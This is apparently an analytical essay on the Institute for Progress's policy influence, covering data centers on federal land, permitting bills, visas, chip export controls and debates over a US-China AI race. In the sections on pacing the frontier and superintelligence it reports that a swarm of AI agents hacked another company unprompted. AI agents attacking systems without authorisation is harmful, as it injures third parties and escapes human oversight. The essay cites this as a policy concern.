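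The largest project is at a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio, where SB Energy is leasing land for a 10-gigawatt data center. OpenAI joined in August, and the partners expect construction to take six years (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). In mid-November, Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026) still described the data center as planned.

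The Energy Department announced a second project in July, at another old enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* reported plans for 2 gigawatts of gas power, more than 2.5 gigawatts of battery storage and over $100 billion in private investment. In South Carolina, the engineering company Amentum is still negotiating a lease at the Savannah River Site. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had also sought proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but is no longer accepting them and is focusing on Ohio and Kentucky.

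The sites in Ohio and Kentucky are the kind IFP had in mind, because the old plants there left behind heavy-duty power lines. But Biden had already ordered the Energy Department to look for sites, and the department published a list of 16 in April 2025, three months before Trump's order.

### Local and environmental objections

People who live near a proposed data center worry about pollution, higher electricity bills and having no say in the project. Building on federal land can make that last problem worse. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), officials are using such land partly to overcome growing local opposition. In *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers*, Meadows (2026) described a project on about 80 acres in Nevada that moved forward without a public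 comment period or town hall. Representative Rashida Tlaib has introduced a bill to ban AI data centers on all federal land.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* would allow these data centers but require them to go through state utility planning, including an analysis of what local customers would pay. It would also rule out oil, gas and nuclear power. That restriction is hard to reconcile with IFP's plan, which relies on gas at first, for speed, and on nuclear power later.

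Supporters reply that the old enrichment sites are already polluted and that Paducah should generate more power than its data center needs, leaving some for nearby homes and businesses. They also point to jobs, though the Paducah project would create 8,000 construction jobs and only 600 permanent ones.

IFP replies that a categorical exclusion removes only a procedure, since the project must still comply with protections such as the Clean Water Act. That is correct for categorical exclusions, but IFP also suggested an exemption from the Endangered Species Act, which is one of those protections. Residents also often learn what a project will do through the NEPA process, so keeping studies secret to discourage lawsuits would deprive them of a source of information that the Clean Water Act doesn't replace.

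### Permitting bills in Congress

A president can speed up agencies but can't change the rules for suing them under NEPA. If IFP is right that litigation causes much of the delay, Congress would have to act to reduce it. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 let agencies adopt one another's categorical exclusions, a provision IFP's playbook relied on. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would cut the time for filing most NEPA lawsuits from six years to 150 days.

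The Senate passed a broader bill on November 19, 2026 (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines and make data centers pay their energy costs, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The data center provision addresses one of the main local complaints. KSFR's *Senate approves controversial bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) named Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, among the bill's most vocal supporters.

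Both bills are meant to speed up permitting. IFP wanted that, as did Trump, the energy industry and many members of both parties, so the shared aim is no reason to credit IFP with the bills.

### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan came out on the same day as Trump's permitting order. In *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig found that many of the plan's environmental and energy recommendations also appear in the order. The Institute for Progress (2025) had addressed many of the same topics in its March submission.

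| Subject | IFP's submission, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting | Special compute zones, categorical exclusions, national security waivers | Federal land, new categorical exclusions, wider use of FAST-41 |
| Energy | All sources, with priority orders for scarce turbines | Keep existing plants running; add on-demand sources, including geothermal and nuclear |
| Research | Large programs on interpretability, hardware security and provably bug-free software | A program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA |
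| Chip security | Looser export limits for chips with location checks | Explore location verification, with no looser limits |
| Talent | Twelve changes to visas, green cards and related rules | Training for American workers, no visa changes |

IFP's proposals match policy most closely on research. IFP had suggested that defense agencies run a major program on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national security and assess foreign models. The Commerce Department gave the institute a similar focus in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has since evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. But AI companies had also asked the government to keep testing models for security risks.

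Many others could also claim credit for the plan's contents. The White House received 10,068 comments on the plan, and IFP collected their recommendations in a database. IAPS says that the provisions on location verification reflect its own proposals. Submissions carried a notice that the government could reuse them without attribution, so the fact that the plan doesn't name its sources isn't evidence against IFP's influence.

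Including a proposal in the plan did not guarantee that agencies would act on it. The Wilson Center judged that by late August 2026 agencies had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Nine more were in progress, and there was too little public evidence to verify the other 33. Agencies had made the most progress where they only needed to publish a document. On data center security, for instance, the government had a draft threat analysis with basic recommendations, but not the binding conditions IFP wanted.

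### Visas for AI researchers

The H-1B is the main temporary visa for jobs that normally require a degree. Congress caps the total number of new H-1Bs for most companies at 85,000 a year, and the government holds a lottery because employers ask for many more. The O-1 visa has no annual limit, but applicants must prove their extraordinary ability with evidence such as prizes or influential publications. Clear guidance on this evidence therefore strongly affects who applies and who succeeds.

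To sponsor a worker for a green card, which allows permanent residence, an employer usually has to advertise the job first to show that no qualified American is available. It can skip this step for jobs on Schedule A, a Labor Department list of occupations with recognized shortages, mainly nursing and physical therapy. IFP wants to add AI occupations to the list.

Biden's October 2023 order on AI took up several of these ideas. It directed agencies to speed up visas for AI experts, clarify the routes to O-1 visas and similar green cards, and consider letting more people renew visas without leaving the country. It also had the Labor Department ask the public which technical occupations belonged on Schedule A. The department asked but added no occupations before Biden left office. The O-1 provisions continued work that Amy Nice had led at the White House before joining IFP.

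Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In its March submission, IFP asked him to take up much of the same agenda, including Schedule A, O-1 guidance and visa renewals inside the country. It also proposed a recruitment program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. IFP presented these proposals as a way to beat China and noted that immigrants had founded 66% of the top American AI startups.

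The administration took the opposite approach. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. The Department of Homeland Security then replaced the equal-chance lottery with a weighted one, which gives four entries to a job at the highest of four government wage levels and one to a job at the lowest.

IFP had criticized the lottery and proposed choosing workers by pay, so it agreed with part of the aim. But Jeremy Neufeld, who leads its immigration work, objected that the wage levels compare workers only with others in the same occupation and area. A senior employee in a poorly paid field can get four entries while a recent graduate with a much higher salary at an AI company gets one or two. Neufeld proposed ranking applicants by the salary they would earn instead.

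Biden's officials already wanted more foreign scientists and could pursue much of that goal through guidance that attracted little attention. Under Trump, immigration was among the most public and partisan issues in Washington, so technical advice on visas had little chance of being adopted quietly. IFP's March submission allows a direct comparison because it gave the same White House advice on both permits and visas. The White House adopted some of the permitting ideas, which suited its existing goals, but left out the visa proposals and the security conditions. This suggests that IFP has had much more success helping officials pursue their goals than changing them.

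## Objections to the China-competition framing, and the replies

The goal IFP shares most fully with officials of both administrations is keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. In its report on Blackwell chips, IFP argued that a strong compute advantage lets American companies train more powerful models than their Chinese rivals. They can also test more new ideas, since AI developers probably now use most of their development compute for internal research rather than for training the models they release. According to the report, the advantage also lets the country support more companies at the frontier, and lets those companies answer more questions with their models and give the models longer to reason about each one.

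IFP's August 2025 essay *Preparing for Launch* calls export controls "a crucial tool" but warns that "they can't maintain our advantage forever". IFP argues that it would be a waste of effort to win a lead and then not use it to steer AI in a better direction.

The best-known critics of the China-competition framing criticize AI companies, government officials or Washington think tanks in general, not IFP by name. Their objections apply to IFP only where it makes the same claims.

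### Racing and the time for safety work

Many people who work on AI safety think that treating AI as a race makes it more dangerous. A developer that fears losing has less time to test a model and more reason to release one it doesn't fully understand. Each government also starts to suspect that the other's safety proposals are meant to slow it down. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He has since become a leading advocate of chip controls.

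The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if the US and China both act on it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, traces the idea through company lobbying and two research organizations, CSET and RAND, but does not mention IFP. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, has therefore supported both IFP and one of the more detailed criticisms of IFP's premise.

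Transformer notes that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The strategy focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* makes a similar case against a US government commission that had called for a race to superintelligence.

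The framing may also weaken the people in China whom Washington would need for an agreement. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how the harm could happen.

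IFP's premise holds despite most of this evidence. More compute would give the United States better models and more of them even if Beijing only wanted AI for its factories, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI. In *The Race to What?*, an essay about Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. That question is harder for IFP, whose list of dividends ends with better and more widely used models and doesn't explain how they would lead to military domination.

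### A lead that buys time

Anthropic replies that a lead over China leaves room for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down. His reasons included recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment, or getting models to do what people intend, could now greatly reduce the risk.

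If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic as arguing for the strictest possible export controls because the United States can pace itself only if China slows down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore wanted Washington to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

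Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, tried to work out how much caution the US lead in compute allows. Parrack estimated that the United States has about nine times China's compute in total, somewhat above Rhodium's estimate, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Researchers can't split their work perfectly into parallel tasks, so 3.5 times the compute might make research only 1.9 times faster. Even so, the United States could use twice as much compute on AI research as China does, keep extending its lead, and use the rest for safety, security and running models.

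This works only if the lead is hard to steal. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take the weights of American models, copy their algorithms or train its own models on their output. He says American labs are not on course to stop a state from doing so. IFP had wanted companies to get faster permits in return for better security, but Trump's permitting order left out the security conditions.

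Someone also has to choose to use the lead for safety. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September, saying the United States must beat China. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, thought that argument made no sense, and added that Amodei could simply slow Anthropic down without waiting for governments. Barrett was criticizing Trump and the heads of AI companies, but Trump's response is also a problem for IFP because it shows a president using the lead as a reason to keep going at full speed, as safety advocates had predicted. By November, however, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, and a White House accord had encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar, though binding limits on the pace of development were still only a proposal.

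### The Launch Sequence

IFP would rather change the order in which technologies arrive than slow AI down. If AI can both design dangerous viruses and help detect them, it matters a great deal which comes first. In August 2025 IFP published the Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals by guest authors for using AI to speed up science and defend against AI's risks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, lists the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage among the contributors. One proposal is to map the connections in mammals' brains, partly to learn how to make AI more robust. In January 2026 IFP opened a rolling call for proposals to "find, scope, and build" more projects, according to IFP's *Tao Burga* page.

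The foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, accepts that misuse and misalignment of AI could soon cause real harm. It estimates that research on these problems makes up only about 2% of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. But IFP agrees with critics who say the AI safety community has relied too much on "brittle, top-down control", such as licensing every model above a certain size. It thinks safety researchers have paid too little attention to what happens once dangerous capabilities spread despite such controls.

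IFP's remedy differs by field. In cybersecurity, the same AI that finds a flaw can help fix it, so speeding up defense may be enough. In biology, vaccines and germ-killing ultraviolet light would take longer to deploy than the worst pandemics take to spread. IFP therefore also wants some restrictions in biology, such as requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. It also considers the harm of delay, since a set of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, could save about 3.6 million lives a year.

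The Launch Sequence is a good answer to the claim that IFP ignores the risks of AI, but a weaker one to the objection about racing. It relies on IFP's idea of an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability in a lab and its wide availability. Export controls may lengthen this period by holding back Chinese developers, but American companies shorten it when they hurry to release their models. Better defenses against hackers and pathogens would also offer only limited protection against a model that its own developer can't control, which was Amodei's worry after the Hugging Face attack. The projects were also still proposals that, in IFP's words, "need people to build them".

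### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

The chip industry complains that the controls are too strict. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tightening them would speed up China's effort to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has said it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. When a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses a sale and has less money for its next chip. The buyer's engineers also keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware, which makes it harder to switch later.

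Several researchers outside the industry share parts of this view, though they criticize US policy rather than IFP. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* holds that the restrictions inspired China to try harder to build a chip industry. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* adds that American companies are losing market share in China and the research funding that came with it. It also finds that the controls have significantly limited China's access to chipmaking equipment. After the Nvidia affair, Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, warned that sweeping new restrictions could help Chinese competitors and recommended targeted enforcement.

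IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to satisfy the customers it already has, so Nvidia would take few sales from it. An estimated 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips come out usable, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. IFP expected China to make enough advanced memory in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's best chips. Every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened. IFP also expects Beijing to protect demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure.

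McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and reached a similar conclusion about supply. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, far more than most analysts expected, they would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's plans showed that its new chips for 2026 would perform worse than its best existing one.

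Another common reply is that China's chip drive is older than the controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) dates the government funding to 2014, eight years before the main restrictions. So the controls didn't start the drive, but they could have sped it up. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an "all-out effort" by China in response to the controls, and Beijing launched a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024.

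The evidence from 2026 supports IFP more clearly on demand than on supply. After Trump approved the H200, Beijing accepted some imports but attached conditions meant to protect its push for self-reliance, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, blames the controls for pushing Chinese companies toward local suppliers, but also says Beijing is steering them away from Nvidia. If Beijing restricts chips that Washington is willing to sell, sales alone can't keep China dependent. In November, Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Her remark is evidence of the mood in Washington,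 but it doesn't show how many chips China can make.

The best evidence against IFP on chip supply is GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Brookings reports that it relies entirely on Chinese chips and is about as good at coding as Anthropic's tools. IFP had described Huawei's chips as unreliable in large clusters, so this result is better than its report would suggest. One good model doesn't show that China has enough chips to train many, or to run them for many customers. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think American pressure could speed the move to domestic chips, but Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look futile.

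Chipmaking tools could decide the matter. IFP cites an analyst who thinks China is unlikely to make much progress with its own immersion lithography machines within ten years. Chinese companies are already testing a prototype, but the Dutch toolmaker ASML sold its first such machine in 2003, and chips as advanced as Huawei's didn't enter production on ASML's machines until 2018. When IFP wrote, most Chinese buyers could still import some older machines that were good enough to make AI chips. IFP's confidence about supply therefore depends partly on a ban on selling them, which governments had not adopted.

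Rhodium's scenarios offer a test of Huang's argument. Under strict controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China in 2030 if Chinese factories expanded slowly, and 5 times as much if they expanded fast. Under a more transactional policy that let Chinese companies rent American compute through American cloud providers, the ratios would be 5 and 3. If strict controls caused the fast expansion and a transactional policy would have kept it slow, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy, but the American lead in 2027 would be larger under strict controls. On these numbers, the dependence argument has to rest on lost revenue or on what happens after 2030.

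### If superintelligence is not near

The value of a few years' lead depends on what AI can do by the end of them. In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI is heading quickly toward superintelligence. A month later Brookings applied this test and came out against strict controls. It judged that simply making models bigger had "hit a wall" and that rival models were becoming interchangeable, so strict controls would shut American companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market without winning them a decisive lead. Brookings was answering former Biden officials and did not mention IFP.

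The plateau had ended by September. AI was improving much faster than in the spring, largely because developers were using it to build its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also shown that AI could cause serious trouble unsupervised. Rhodium notes that AI can't yet build its successors without human help, but thinks it may be getting close. Brookings' case for looser controls depended on slow progress, so the same reasoning now favors tighter ones.

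Fast AI progress helps IFP's case less against critics who doubt that being first matters so much. Lawfare argues that rivals would soon copy AI-based military capabilities, so a temporary lead would bring "only minimal rewards". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also questions whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. These objections depend on how quickly capabilities spread, not on whether AGI is two years away or twenty. IFP already assumes that the lead is temporary. But if Lawfare is right, the lead is valuable mainly because it gives the United States time to build defenses, and IFP's argument depends much more on projects like those in the Launch Sequence.

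If very powerful AI is only a few years away, Nvidia's case is weaker, because the chips China can buy now matter more than the industry it might have in 2035. But the safety advocates' objection becomes more pressing, since there is less time to test models, build defenses and negotiate with Beijing.

Chatham House instead objects that Washington treats chips as a prize to withhold or trade away. Washington's reversals leave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan unable to plan. Developers can also get more out of the chips they have, as DeepSeek did with better use of memory and synthetic data. Chatham House wants additional controls that would limit large training runs and restrict who can query advanced models or use them through the cloud. IFP and its allies can reply that efficiency hasn't removed the need for chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its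 biggest constraint, most recently in December 2025. American companies can use many of the same techniques, and they have more chips.

The CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. IFP takes a similar position in *Preparing for Launch*. The remaining disagreement is about how broad the restrictions should be and how much lost business the delay is worth.

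### Whether Beijing would keep an agreement

Advocates of engagement believe that the controls impede cooperation with China on AI safety, which they value more than an American lead. The Cairo Review essay, which blames policymakers and "most think tanks" in Washington, argues that no set of safety rules can work worldwide without China and that American policy has blocked progress toward one. It also warns of a war over Taiwan, which Beijing might move against if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there.

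Events in 2026 suggest that export controls make cooperation harder but don't rule it out. In September, while strict limits on the best chips were still in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, BIS issued its remote access rule days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. But a hotline requires little of either government, while an agreement to limit AI development would require each to give up something valuable and trust that the other had done the same.

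Amodei's September plan puts coordination with authoritarian governments last of its three steps and stresses how hard it would be to verify their compliance. Embedded evaluators could verify compliance inside American companies, but Beijing would have to let people it didn't control into Chinese companies. If it would accept such checks, the controls might be worth trading for an agreement, and refusing to discuss them could be a serious mistake. Otherwise, a compute lead is the better protection because it doesn't depend on China's good faith.

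A large US lead could also affect which agreements Beijing would sign. China might accept limits to stop the United States from pulling further ahead, or it might refuse any deal that kept it in second place. IFP's Blackwell report calculates in detail what the United States would lose by selling chips, but doesn't cover what Beijing might offer on AI safety in exchange for the chips.
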